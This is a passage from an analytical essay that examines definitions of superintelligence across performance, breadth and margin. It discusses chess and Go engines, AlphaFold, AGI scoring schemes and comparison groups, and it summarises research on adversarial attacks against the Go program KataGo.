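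*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller 2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human abilities, describes both Deep Blue and AlphaZero as narrow but considers Deep Blue narrower. This is true if "AlphaZero" means the learning method, which could learn more than one game. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the trained chess network was as narrow as Deep Blue and could not play Go either.

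Genewein and colleagues draw a similar distinction when discussing AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a learning agent. They argue that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, the right comparison is with a language model's architecture and training algorithm. A fair comparison with a trained model would require giving AIXI the same training data first, since otherwise it would compare an ability to learn with knowledge already acquired.

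Bostrom's definition is about performance, so it applies most naturally to systems that are already trained. Letting AlphaZero train for each task before being tested on it would not make it much broader, because its engineers had to supply the rules of each game and start again with an untrained network, whereas a person who learns Go can still play chess.

Even as a method, AlphaZero applied to only a small part of what people do. It needed two-player games in which both players could see the whole board, the rules were known exactly and the result was clear. It also had to play millions of practice games. Nobody can write down the rules of a criminal trial precisely enough for a computer to rehearse it millions of times, and the result of a marriage counselling session is much harder to score than that of a chess game.

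AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, is a narrow system that has mattered far more to science. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does in the body. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, often almost as accurately as an experiment, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

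Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaFold as an ASI because it is superhuman in only one domain. Biologists still have to decide which disease to study, design clinical trials and persuade people to fund them, which takes many abilities that AlphaFold lacks.

It is also a little odd to call AlphaFold superhuman, because no biologist can work out the shape of a large protein just by thinking about it. Biologists use laboratory equipment to do this, so AlphaFold is better compared with a laboratory than with an unaided person. A calculator also outperforms people at something they do badly unaided. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) puts protein-folding predictors and pocket calculators in the same class, while acknowledging that they differ greatly in complexity. He calls them "savants", systems that greatly exceed human performance in only one or a few domains.

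### Weak spots within a domain

A system that is far better than humans on average can still be worse than them at parts of the same domain. One of Bostrom's examples is Dr. Fill, a program that entered an American crossword tournament in 2012. It perfectly completed the puzzle that people found hardest, but failed on a couple of puzzles that required spelling words backwards or writing answers diagonally.

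Stockfish misjudges some chess positions. A forum post describes the "fortress", a position in which one player has fewer pieces but the other cannot break through. A human can see that the stronger side will shuffle its pieces forever and that the game is a draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for the stronger side until its search reaches the point at which the rules declare a draw. According to a comment on the post, the developers have not prioritized fixing this because fortresses are rare and the extra code has not added enough playing strength to be worthwhile.

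This flaw does little to help a human opponent. A player who recognises fortresses better than Stockfish must still survive long enough to build one, and a fortress only secures a draw.

The flaws in Go programs are more serious. In 2014, Bostrom thought these programs might beat the human world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, by four games to one in 2016. KataGo, a later program, is also superhuman by ordinary standards. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes a program trained specifically to exploit KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it.

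The attacking program's best strategy uses the basic rule that a group of stones is captured when the opponent surrounds it and fills its remaining empty points. The program places some stones where KataGo will encircle them, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. A competent human would notice the danger, but KataGo usually behaves as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it.

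Letting KataGo search for longer does not fully protect it. Wang and colleagues report that their program could beat KataGo even when it searched with ten million "visits" per move, a measure of how much it looks ahead. One member of the team, an expert Go player, also learned the attack and won convincingly against a range of superhuman Go programs without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood new programs trained to get around them. In February 2024 KataGo's developers added more of these positions. The researchers then trained another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring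 and won 56% of its games against the updated KataGo at 65,536 visits per move. The original attack had won more often against an undefended KataGo, so the extra training probably made attacks harder without removing the weakness.

KataGo still plays far better than any human against opponents who play Go normally, but its record against them is a poor guide to how it will do against someone looking for a weakness. A human champion who lost to the ring trick would probably spot it within a game or two, whereas KataGo does not learn between games unless somebody retrains it.

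Bostrom's definition does not specify whether a system must exceed human performance only on average or also in its worst cases. The average seems good enough in many domains. For example, a system that makes far fewer diagnostic errors than the best doctors is a better diagnostician, even if it occasionally misses something obvious. But weak spots matter much more in war, negotiation and litigation, where an opponent can look for them and exploit them repeatedly. If a general won 97 out of 100 battles and lost the other three to the same simple trick, opponents would soon use that trick in every battle.

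### Thousands of programs behind one switchboard

Suppose an engineer collects thousands of narrow programs, each far better than any human in a different domain, and builds a switchboard that sends each request to the right one. Chess positions go to Stockfish and amino-acid sequences to AlphaFold, but users see only one system that seems good at everything.

The argument against Fritz does not apply to this bundle, which is superior in more than one domain. The definition also does not require one program to do all the work. Bostrom allows that a sufficiently capable group could be a superintelligence, and Genewein and colleagues say that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel. If the bundle outperformed humans by a wide margin in virtually all domains of interest, it would be hard to justify excluding it merely because it was a bundle.

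A simple switchboard probably would not be enough, though, because many tasks people care about draw on several domains at once. Suppose a drug company is deciding whether to settle a patent dispute. It must work out how its molecule differs from a rival's, whether a judge would find the difference important, and how much the rival could afford to pay. The chemistry affects which legal arguments are available, and those arguments affect which chemical tests are worth running. A switchboard that sent the whole problem to either the chemistry program or the law program would leave out the other subject.

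The engineer could write another program for patent disputes about drugs, but there are too many combinations to write a program for each. A thousand programs make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. The switchboard would instead have to divide up each problem, decide which results mattered and resolve disagreements between programs. If it could do this well for any problem, it would already have much of what we mean by general intelligence.

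The bundle would also have no program for a domain that did not exist when the engineer compiled the list, such as a newly invented board game. A human could learn the game within hours, but the engineer would have to build another program before the bundle could play it.

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an answer to this problem, which was that one of the services in such a collection could develop new services. Given an unfamiliar task, the development systems would gather data, then train and test a program to do it. The collection could therefore learn to do almost anything, even though each program had a limited job. Drexler concluded that AI could provide superintelligent capabilities in every area without a single agent that had all of them and pursued its own goals.

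This answers much of the objection about new domains. The problem of combining domains remains, but planning and coordination could also be services, with people choosing among the plans. This might work very well when people have time to choose. But in a cyberattack that unfolds within seconds, a system that had to wait for a person to approve each plan would probably perform much worse than one that could act alone.

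Drexler's proposal matters most to debates about safety, because a collection of services might be easier to control than a single agent. It matters less to Bostrom's definition, which does not mention agency. The collection would meet that definition if it performed as well as Drexler envisaged, although one might prefer to say that people had access to superintelligence, rather than that they had built *a* superintelligence.

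Since 2019, AI companies have mostly taken a different route, training large general models and then letting them use specialised tools such as calculators and search engines. A general model could also use Stockfish when asked for a chess move. It would still be a kind of switchboard, but one that could also discuss the patent dispute. A test of whether this system was a superintelligence would have to cover the model and its tools together, and Stockfish would help in only one of the many domains in which they had to excel.

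### Superintelligence in a named domain

Bostrom allows the word "superintelligence" for some narrow systems, but only with a qualifier. He thinks some kinds of domain-specific superintelligence could be important, such as an "engineering superintelligence", an intellect that vastly outperforms the best current human minds in engineering. He uses the unqualified word only for systems with superhuman general intelligence.

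A domain-specific superintelligence needs less breadth than a general one, but it still needs a very large lead over the best human. Erler and Müller seem too generous in counting Deep Blue as one. It beat Kasparov by one point over six games, a year after losing to him, so it hardly outperformed the best human "vastly".

Stockfish has a much better claim to being a chess superintelligence. Bostrom's definition requires vastly better performance in the domain, and a player can be vastly better at chess while misjudging a few unusual positions. The forum post denies Stockfish the label because it does not understand every position better than every human, which is a stricter standard than Bostrom's. KataGo is a harder case, since a human expert who knows the right trick can beat it.

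Sotos dislikes the related phrase "narrow superintelligence" because it is wordy and, in his view, corrupts the definition of superintelligence. He has a point, because if a newspaper shortened "chess superintelligence" to "superintelligence", it would turn a claim about one board game into a claim about medicine, law and nearly everything else. His word "savant" avoids that problem, but it usually describes a person and doesn't name the domain. "Chess superintelligence" is clearer as long as writers keep the word "chess".

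Whether a system is dangerous is a separate question from whether it is a superintelligence. Sotos also argues that savants deserve more attention than superintelligence, because malicious people could use narrow biotechnology software to design a pandemic before any superintelligence exists. The neuroscientist Christof Koch makes a similar point in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), where he imagines a narrow investment program that starts a war because it has bet on industries the war would affect.

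Some domains are also much broader than others. Chess has a fixed board and a short list of rules, but an engineer designing a hospital has to estimate costs, interpret regulations and find out what the doctors and nurses need. An engineering superintelligence would therefore have to be good at many things that people don't normally call engineering.

The same is true of the moral adviser that Erler and Müller discuss, following a proposal by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. This AI would be better informed than any human moral expert and better at processing information. Erler and Müller say it would not have to be an AGI. They also imagine people consulting separate superintelligent advisers about their morals, careers and health, and perhaps asking the moral adviser to balance the advice.

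Someone deciding whether to move an elderly parent into a care home needs to understand the parent's illness, the family's finances and how everyone involved is likely to feel. An adviser that knew only moral philosophy would not be much help. It could get the medical and financial facts from other systems, but it would still need to know what to ask them and how to interpret the answers. It would also be much harder to show that this adviser was superhuman than to show that Stockfish is, because people who disagree about ethics would disagree about which advice was best.

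## Breadth: performance across virtually all domains

Breadth and performance can improve separately. A chess superintelligence could become a general superintelligence by gaining other abilities, without getting any better at chess. A system that did everything about as well as people do would instead have to get much better at nearly every task.

### Performance and generality

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems separately on performance and generality, their word for breadth. Their table has six levels of performance and two columns for generality. The examples date from 2023, and each system's placement is approximate.

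| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | an unskilled human, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
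| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none (this cell is ASI) |

Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small jobs for pay, so it handles many kinds of task with no AI at all.

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. Without this restriction, a program that knew a few hundred words of Welsh would be in the 99th percentile for Welsh, because so few of the world's adults speak it.

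Morris and colleagues rate a general AI system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so great strength in a few does not raise its rating. In 2023 they rated the leading chatbots "Emerging" overall. The chatbots were already "Competent" at short essays and simple programming, but still "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

Morris and colleagues think an ASI might do things that people cannot do at all, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. But their definition does not require the large lead over humans that Bostrom's does, so a system slightly better than the best human at every task would qualify.

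Many possible systems don't fit well into just two categories, narrow and general. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work, for example, would be much broader than Stockfish but much narrower than a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore grade generality on five levels, up to the entire range of human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for such systems, presents these levels as an alternative to treating generality as all or nothing. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps the two categories and adds a "specialized generalist" stage between them. These finer distinctions are useful for describing systems that fall short of superintelligence, but a superintelligence has to be at or near the top of any such scale.

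It is hard to say how close to all domains "virtually all" must be. Morris and colleagues do not specify the percentage of tasks a general system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks, and they say testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. This is in some tension with a threshold below 100%, because a persistent tester could probably find a few such tasks for any system.

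### Four machines and ten domains

The way one combines results across domains matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are ten domains, and the best human in each scores 0. A score of +3 or more counts as greatly exceeding that human, and a negative score means doing worse.

| System | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Domains at +3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | +10 in one, −10 in nine | −8 | −10 | 10% |
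| Jagged system | +10 in seven, −2 in three | 6.4 | −2 | 70% |
| Slight leader | +1 in all ten | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Clear leader | +4 in all ten | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The jagged system has the highest mean, (7 × 10 − 3 × 2) / 10 = 6.4, but it is not a superintelligence because it is worse than the best human in three of the ten domains. The clear leader easily meets the definition despite its lower mean.

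A jagged profile is a pattern of abilities far above human level in some domains and below it in others. Since the comparison here is with the best human in each domain, a machine that scored −2 at negotiation might still negotiate better than almost everyone alive. It would lose only to the best negotiators, but those are the people a government or a large company would send.

The mean gives the wrong ranking because huge leads in some domains offset failures in others. One fix is to cap each score at +3, so that a system gets no extra credit once it greatly exceeds the best human. The jagged system's mean then falls to 1.5, and the clear leader's is 3. The capped mean ranks these two correctly, but it still puts the jagged system above the slight leader, even though the slight leader never loses to a human in any domain.

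Using the minimum prevents this kind of compensation. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, uses such a rule. It calls an AGI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game and is never outperformed in any, provided that human experts don't judge its play to be below average. Both leaders in the table would pass if their domains were games. So would a machine that won at one game and drew at all the others, which is much less than Bostrom requires. A minimum of +3 would restore his margin but allow no exceptions, whereas he requires that margin only in "virtually all" domains.

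The share of domains passed fits Bostrom's wording best. It also avoids deciding whether a lead of +10 in chess is worth as much as +10 in medicine, because each domain counts only as passed or failed. But someone still has to choose what share is enough. A threshold of 95% allows five failures in a hundred domains but none in ten, because nine out of ten is only 90%.

The result also depends on how finely the list divides each domain. Suppose the jagged system's seven strong domains are branches of science, and someone splits each into ten specialities that keep the original domain's score. The system now passes 70 of 73 domains, or 96%. If someone instead splits its three weak domains into ten parts each, it passes 7 of 37, or 19%. The system is the same in both cases, and neither list is obviously wrong, since organic and inorganic chemistry are separate fields, as are selling houses and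 settling strikes.

Dividing domains more finely can also lower the minimum, because a domain's score is usually an average over its parts, and the worst part will be at or below that average. If the list went down to single types of chess position, even Stockfish would fail on fortresses, and the clear leader's +4 might likewise be an average that includes some weakness. To keep the list useful, division has to stop where a failure would no longer make much practical difference, which is a matter of judgement.

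### A formula for coverage

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to make the requirement exact. The scale takes its name from an astronomer's ranking of civilisations by the energy they use, and its highest level is superintelligence. Chojecki sorts test tasks into families, such as programming or web research, and compares the AI with a group of human experts on each one. For a family *F*, the standardized margin is

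*m*(*F*) = (AI's average quality − experts' average quality) / *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The AI passes the family if *m*(*F*) is at least some threshold *ζ*, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage is then

*Γ* = number of families passed / total number of families

and a superintelligence needs a *Γ* of at least 0.95.

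Because it divides by *σ*, this threshold measures how confident one can be that the AI is ahead, and reveals little about how far ahead it is. It therefore doesn't capture "greatly exceeds in virtually all domains". Suppose the AI averages 0.81 and the experts 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks, *σ* is 0.02 and the margin is 0.5, so the AI fails. With 400 tasks, *σ* is 0.005 and the margin is 2, so it passes, even though its lead is the same and only the test is longer. The slight leader from the invented example could reach full coverage in this way.

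Dividing by the standard deviation alone would remove the problem. The margin would then be about 0.1 regardless of the number of tasks, and one could require a much larger margin. The statistical test would still be useful for checking that the lead was not due to luck.

The formula also relies on a given list of families and weights them equally, so it has the same problem with splitting and merging domains. Chojecki is inconsistent about exceptions. The formal condition requires both coverage of 0.95 and a pass in every family, which would make coverage 1. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the lower figure "as a reminder". The difference matters if the experts already get perfect marks in one family, because no system could beat them there. Requiring a pass in every family would then make superintelligence impossible, while requiring only 0.95 coverage would allow that exception if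 there were at least twenty families.

Chojecki's superintelligence must also meet several other conditions, including continued self-improvement and high output for its cost. A machine that outperformed experts in every family but was extremely expensive to run would fail on this scale, although Bostrom's definition does not mention expense.

### The ten-domain test

Hendrycks and colleagues give the most detailed list of domains, though they designed it to detect AGI rather than superintelligence. The ten domains count equally toward the score. The test consists of task descriptions with examples, which anyone can use to grade a system by hand.

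| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
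| Long-term memory storage | Recall the end of a story read yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are a good record of how uneven GPT-5's abilities were in 2025, but they are no guide to the models that have replaced it. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still relied on the original figures.

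Even a total of 100% would not show that a system was superintelligent. The marks stop at the level of a proficient adult, so a machine that can prove famous conjectures gets the same 10% for mathematics as one that is good at calculus. Like the cap in the invented example, this limit usefully keeps a huge lead in one domain from inflating the total. A test for superintelligence would need the same breadth but much harder tasks.

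Some of the weights within the equally weighted domains are also surprising. Planning, which falls under on-the-spot reasoning, is worth 1% of the total, the same as judging simple patterns in music. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they weighted the ten domains equally to favour breadth and that other weightings could be reasonable. For Bostrom's purposes planning should count for more, because he is interested in abilities with economic or strategic significance.

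### Which domains belong on the list

Physical skill is the most common omission. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, the theory behind the ten-domain test grew out of work that lists sixteen broad human abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones. They want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors", but they don't separate the two cleanly, since they keep sight and hearing and drop touch. Burnell and colleagues also leave touch and smell out of their detailed list, though they grant that both would help a system designed for cooking or manufacturing. They do include control of a body or a robot as one kind of output.

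*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) goes to the other extreme. Half of its generality score depends on sensorimotor ability and the other half is divided among four kinds of reasoning, on the grounds that the body is central to human cognition. A machine without a body could therefore never score above 50%, even if it surpassed every scientist, lawyer and general. The body's role in human cognition is a poor reason to mark down a machine that performs well at cognitive tasks without one, though it may be a good reason to expect such a machine to be hard to build.

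The case for including social skill on the list is much stronger, because persuasion, negotiation and leadership all depend on it. The ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues covers it under other domains rather than separately, with empathy under common sense, reading faces under vision, and working out what others believe under reasoning. In one of their examples, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, and the question is whether she is likely to know that the crisps inside, which she can't see, are mouldy. GPT-5 earned full marks for this kind of question in 2025. But a system that can infer what Mary knows may still be unable to persuade her to change her vote.

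Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as one of ten separate faculties, which makes a weakness in it harder to overlook. They would report a result for each faculty, and they hold that a system that lags behind humans in even one cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Tests for superintelligence would have to include contests against skilled people, such as long negotiations in which the other side could lie.

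Wisdom is missing from both lists of ten. It is partly an ability, such as seeing that a profitable plan could ruin everyone in thirty years, and partly a tendency to act on what one sees. Burnell and colleagues treat tendencies, including willingness to take risks, separately from cognitive abilities. That seems right, because an investor who gambles away a fortune may understand the odds perfectly. The list should therefore include good judgement without requiring the tendency to act on it. Good judgement is hard to test, though, because nobody can fully grade advice about the next thirty years until they have passed.

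Taste raises a different problem, because people disagree about whether a new work is any good. Partly for that reason, Burnell and colleagues do not make creativity a separate faculty, though they do test abilities that contribute to it, such as producing a wide variety of ideas. Morris and colleagues want any test of AGI to include creativity and tasks that have artistic value. If critics cannot agree on who the best living poet is, it is unclear whose poems should count as 0 on the scale. A blind test could show that most readers preferred the machine's poems, but popular poems are not always the best ones.

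Scientists need taste, as artists do. A mathematician, for example, has to decide which theorems are worth proving. A machine that could prove any theorem it was given, but could not tell an important one from a trivial one, would still need people to choose its problems. A list that omitted taste because it is hard to score would therefore overstate how much of mathematics the machine had mastered.

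### When one weak domain holds back the rest

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but 0% for storing long-term memories, leaving it with a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine, in which one defective part limits the power of the whole machine.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds this idea into the arithmetic. In place of the ordinary mean of *n* domain scores *s*, he uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

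*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *sₙ*^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, low scores count more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* goes to minus infinity. For a system that scores 100% in one domain and 4% in another, the ordinary mean is 52%, the geometric mean 20%, the harmonic mean about 8% and the minimum 4%.

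Fourati applies this to the published scores of GPT-5, which average 58% in his version. Their geometric mean is 16% and their harmonic mean is 0%. His preferred measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Raising GPT-5's score for memory storage from 0% to 30% would raise the ordinary mean by three points and the geometric mean to more than 50%.

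Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The 16% depends on the number chosen, and one a thousand times smaller would halve it without any change in GPT-5's abilities. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak evidence that the measure is right, because the percentage on such a test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles.

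A more basic question is whether other abilities depend on the weak one. Fourati points out that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, but this does not show that any one ability is necessary for the rest. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, and two years later he scored above average on an intelligence test. He could reason well within a conversation, but he could not have followed a lawsuit for three years or run a company, because he would not have remembered what had happened the week before.

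An AI without memory would perform worse in much the same places. It might still prove a theorem in one sitting as well as before, but it might fail at half the entries on a list of occupations, whereas it would fail at only one in ten on a list of faculties. The list of occupations is more informative for deciding whether a system is a superintelligence, since it shows how far the damage spreads.

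The damage a weakness does also depends on whether the system can work around it. A model that cannot store new memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the underlying defect. They also argue that rereading takes too much computation and becomes unwieldy when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, the defect will show up in performance on long tasks. If a workaround did succeed on those tasks, a definition based on performance would give no reason to discount it.

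A simple workaround can greatly improve a model's performance. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software for connecting models to the test, in which an AI has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goal without instructions. With software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. The model had apparently missed more than a third of the marks because it lost track of its own reasoning. This does not show that long-term memory is a solved problem, because keeping track of one's reasoning through a puzzle is much easier than learning a job over several months.

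Anyone testing for superintelligence would have to decide which of these aids to allow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that testers do not control the theory behind the ten domains, but it classes the conditions for memory tests as discretionary. Burnell and colleagues suggest testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving the human participants the same tools. They admit that this can defeat the purpose of a particular test, since a system that searches the internet for the date of a battle has not shown that it remembers it. For judging breadth, though, giving the machine and a team of lawyers the same three-year case, with the same access to files and notes, would be more useful than asking either to recite a shopping list from the day before.

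## Margin: how far above humans, and above which humans

Bostrom's 2014 definition gives no figure for the margin and refers only to "humans", but other writers have given figures and named particular groups of people. Their standards differ so much that a machine can qualify as a superintelligence under one and fall well short under another.

### Four comparison groups

People differ enormously at any kind of cognitive work, so there is no single "human level", as Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out. Most definitions therefore specify which humans they mean. The usual choices, from weakest to strongest, are the median person, the best expert in each field, a large organisation of experts, and humans equipped with AI.

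Suppose a machine can find a new antibiotic in five years. The other figures in this example are equally invented.

| Who does the work | Time needed | Is the machine faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | never succeeds | yes |
| Best single expert | 30 years | yes |
| Company with 10,000 specialists | 10 years | yes |
| The same company using AI | 3 years | no |

If the machine had a similar position in every other domain, it would reach the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, which compares a system with individual people, but it would fail a standard that compares it with people using AI.

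The distances between the groups vary by domain. In 1999 Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their side's moves. Ten thousand engineers can design an airliner that no single engineer could, because they can divide up the work, but players can't divide up a chess move that way. A machine slightly better than Magnus Carlsen would therefore probably outplay any organisation that had no computers, but one slightly better than the best aircraft engineer would be far worse than Boeing at designing an airliner. Anyone with Stockfish on a phone can beat Carlsen, so in chess the last group is far ahead of the other three.

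### Grades of performance, and ceilings

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, grades a machine's performance within a single domain:

| Grade | Standard |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | worse than most humans |
| Par-human | about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others |
| Weakly superhuman | beats every human most of the time, and most humans all of the time |
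| Strongly superhuman | better than every human by a significant margin |
| Optimal | nothing could do better |

Deep Blue was at best weakly superhuman in 1997, when it beat Kasparov by a single point. Stockfish is strongly superhuman, and Schaeffer's draughts program is optimal.

The first four grades compare the machine with people, while "optimal" compares it with the best performance possible in the domain. That limit is above human level in some domains, such as draughts, but not in others. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), two careful adults will always draw, so a perfect machine is optimal without being superhuman.

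Yudkowsky requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain. Allowing optimal performance solves the problem that noughts and crosses poses for Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", since no machine can greatly exceed people at a game they can already play perfectly. But it also means that if people were nearly optimal at everything, a machine that closed the small remaining gap would count as a superintelligence, even though hardly anyone would notice the difference.

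How far a system can surpass humans also depends on how broadly the domain is defined. Yudkowsky remarks that a superintelligence could not beat a competent person on the noughts-and-crosses board, but that it might sabotage the other player if it badly wanted to win a real game. Unlike the board game, getting one's way with another person leaves a lot of room for superhuman skill.

Near a ceiling, the size of a lead depends on how one measures it. Suppose the best human typist copies 99.9% of words correctly and a machine copies 99.99%. The machine is ahead by 0.09 percentage points, which sounds trivial. But it makes one mistake in 10,000 words where the typist makes ten, and it has closed nine tenths of the distance to perfection:

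(99.99 − 99.9) / (100 − 99.9) = 0.9

It is hard to say whether this machine "greatly exceeds" the typist. The two are equally good for copying out a recipe, but the difference could matter a great deal for copying a million medical records.

### Errors that nobody can predict

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, an encyclopedia site for which Yudkowsky wrote a lot, sets a standard based on a machine's mistakes instead of its average lead. The entry calls a machine "efficient" relative to a group of people if it meets two conditions.

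The epistemic condition is that nobody in the group can predict the direction of the machine's errors. If the machine estimates that a quantity *X* equals *x*, a person who hears the estimate should also expect *X* to be *x*, on average. A superintelligence might be unable to calculate exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if people could tell in advance that its estimate would be 10% too high, the machine could follow the same reasoning and lower the estimate itself.

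The instrumental condition is that nobody in the group can find a plan that would serve the machine's own goals better than the plan it has chosen:

EU(machine's plan) ≥ EU(any plan a human can think of)

Here EU is expected utility, the average value of a plan's possible results by the machine's own preferences.

The stock market is the nearest familiar example of the epistemic condition. Share prices often turn out to have been wrong, but according to Arbital, nobody can reliably predict 10% changes in the prices of large American companies over a month. Similarly, an amateur chess player who thinks a modern chess program has made a mistake should assume that the move is good and that they have misjudged it.

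Strong players have less reason to defer to these programs. Stockfish fails the epistemic condition in fortress positions, because a good player can predict that it will overrate the side with more pieces. KataGo fails both conditions when facing the encircling attack, because someone who knows the trick can predict that it will treat its stones as safe and can also see the move that would save them.

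Efficiency is therefore different from a large lead. Stockfish is far better than humans at chess but is not efficient. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is efficient, even though people can play the game equally well. Arbital describes a machine that was efficient relative to all of humanity, in all domains, as "almost surely superintelligent". In principle such a machine could only match the best human idea in every field, but it would probably still be far ahead on the projects that matter most, because large projects draw on many fields at once and no person has the best ideas in all of them.

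The comparison has to give both sides the same information, since someone who has just hidden a coin knows better than any machine where it is. Even with equal information, large companies are far from efficient. Arbital notes that share prices often rise as soon as a company dismisses a chief executive whom investors had long thought a mistake.

A commenter on the entry offers a proof that every superintelligence is efficient. If people could predict one of its errors, the machine could too, because it is better at prediction, and it would correct the error. The proof is weak because it assumes that the machine is also better than people at predicting its own errors. KataGo is better than people at nearly everything in Go except noticing one blind spot, and Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a similar exception.

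Another commenter objects that very little changes when a machine becomes smarter than people in every way. A machine could be dangerous or very profitable long before that, they say, and the threshold mainly marks how hard it has become for humans to do anything useful. The reply on the page is that efficiency helps people reason about machines they already assume to be very capable. If someone predicts that such a machine will follow a certain plan, and an ordinary person can see a better plan for the same goals, the prediction is probably wrong. That is a good use for the idea, but efficiency is still not a practical test, because showing that a real machine was efficient would require checking that nobody alive could improve on any of its plans.

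### Ten years of work by a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They set the bar this high partly to avoid having to decide where one individual ends and a group begins, since a single ASI might run as millions of copies. They grant that a system no better than expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, because no human is an expert in everything, but they place it between AGI and ASI.

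They define a group's performance as the best that well-coordinated people, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through one brilliant individual or a team of the ideal size. Such a group can never do worse than its best member, so the definition handles cases like Kasparov's game against the world, in which one player beat a large group. It is also far more effective than any real company.

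Under this definition, an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of these experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. With 20,000 experts, for example, the ASI would have to do better within a year than the group does in 200,000 person-years of work.

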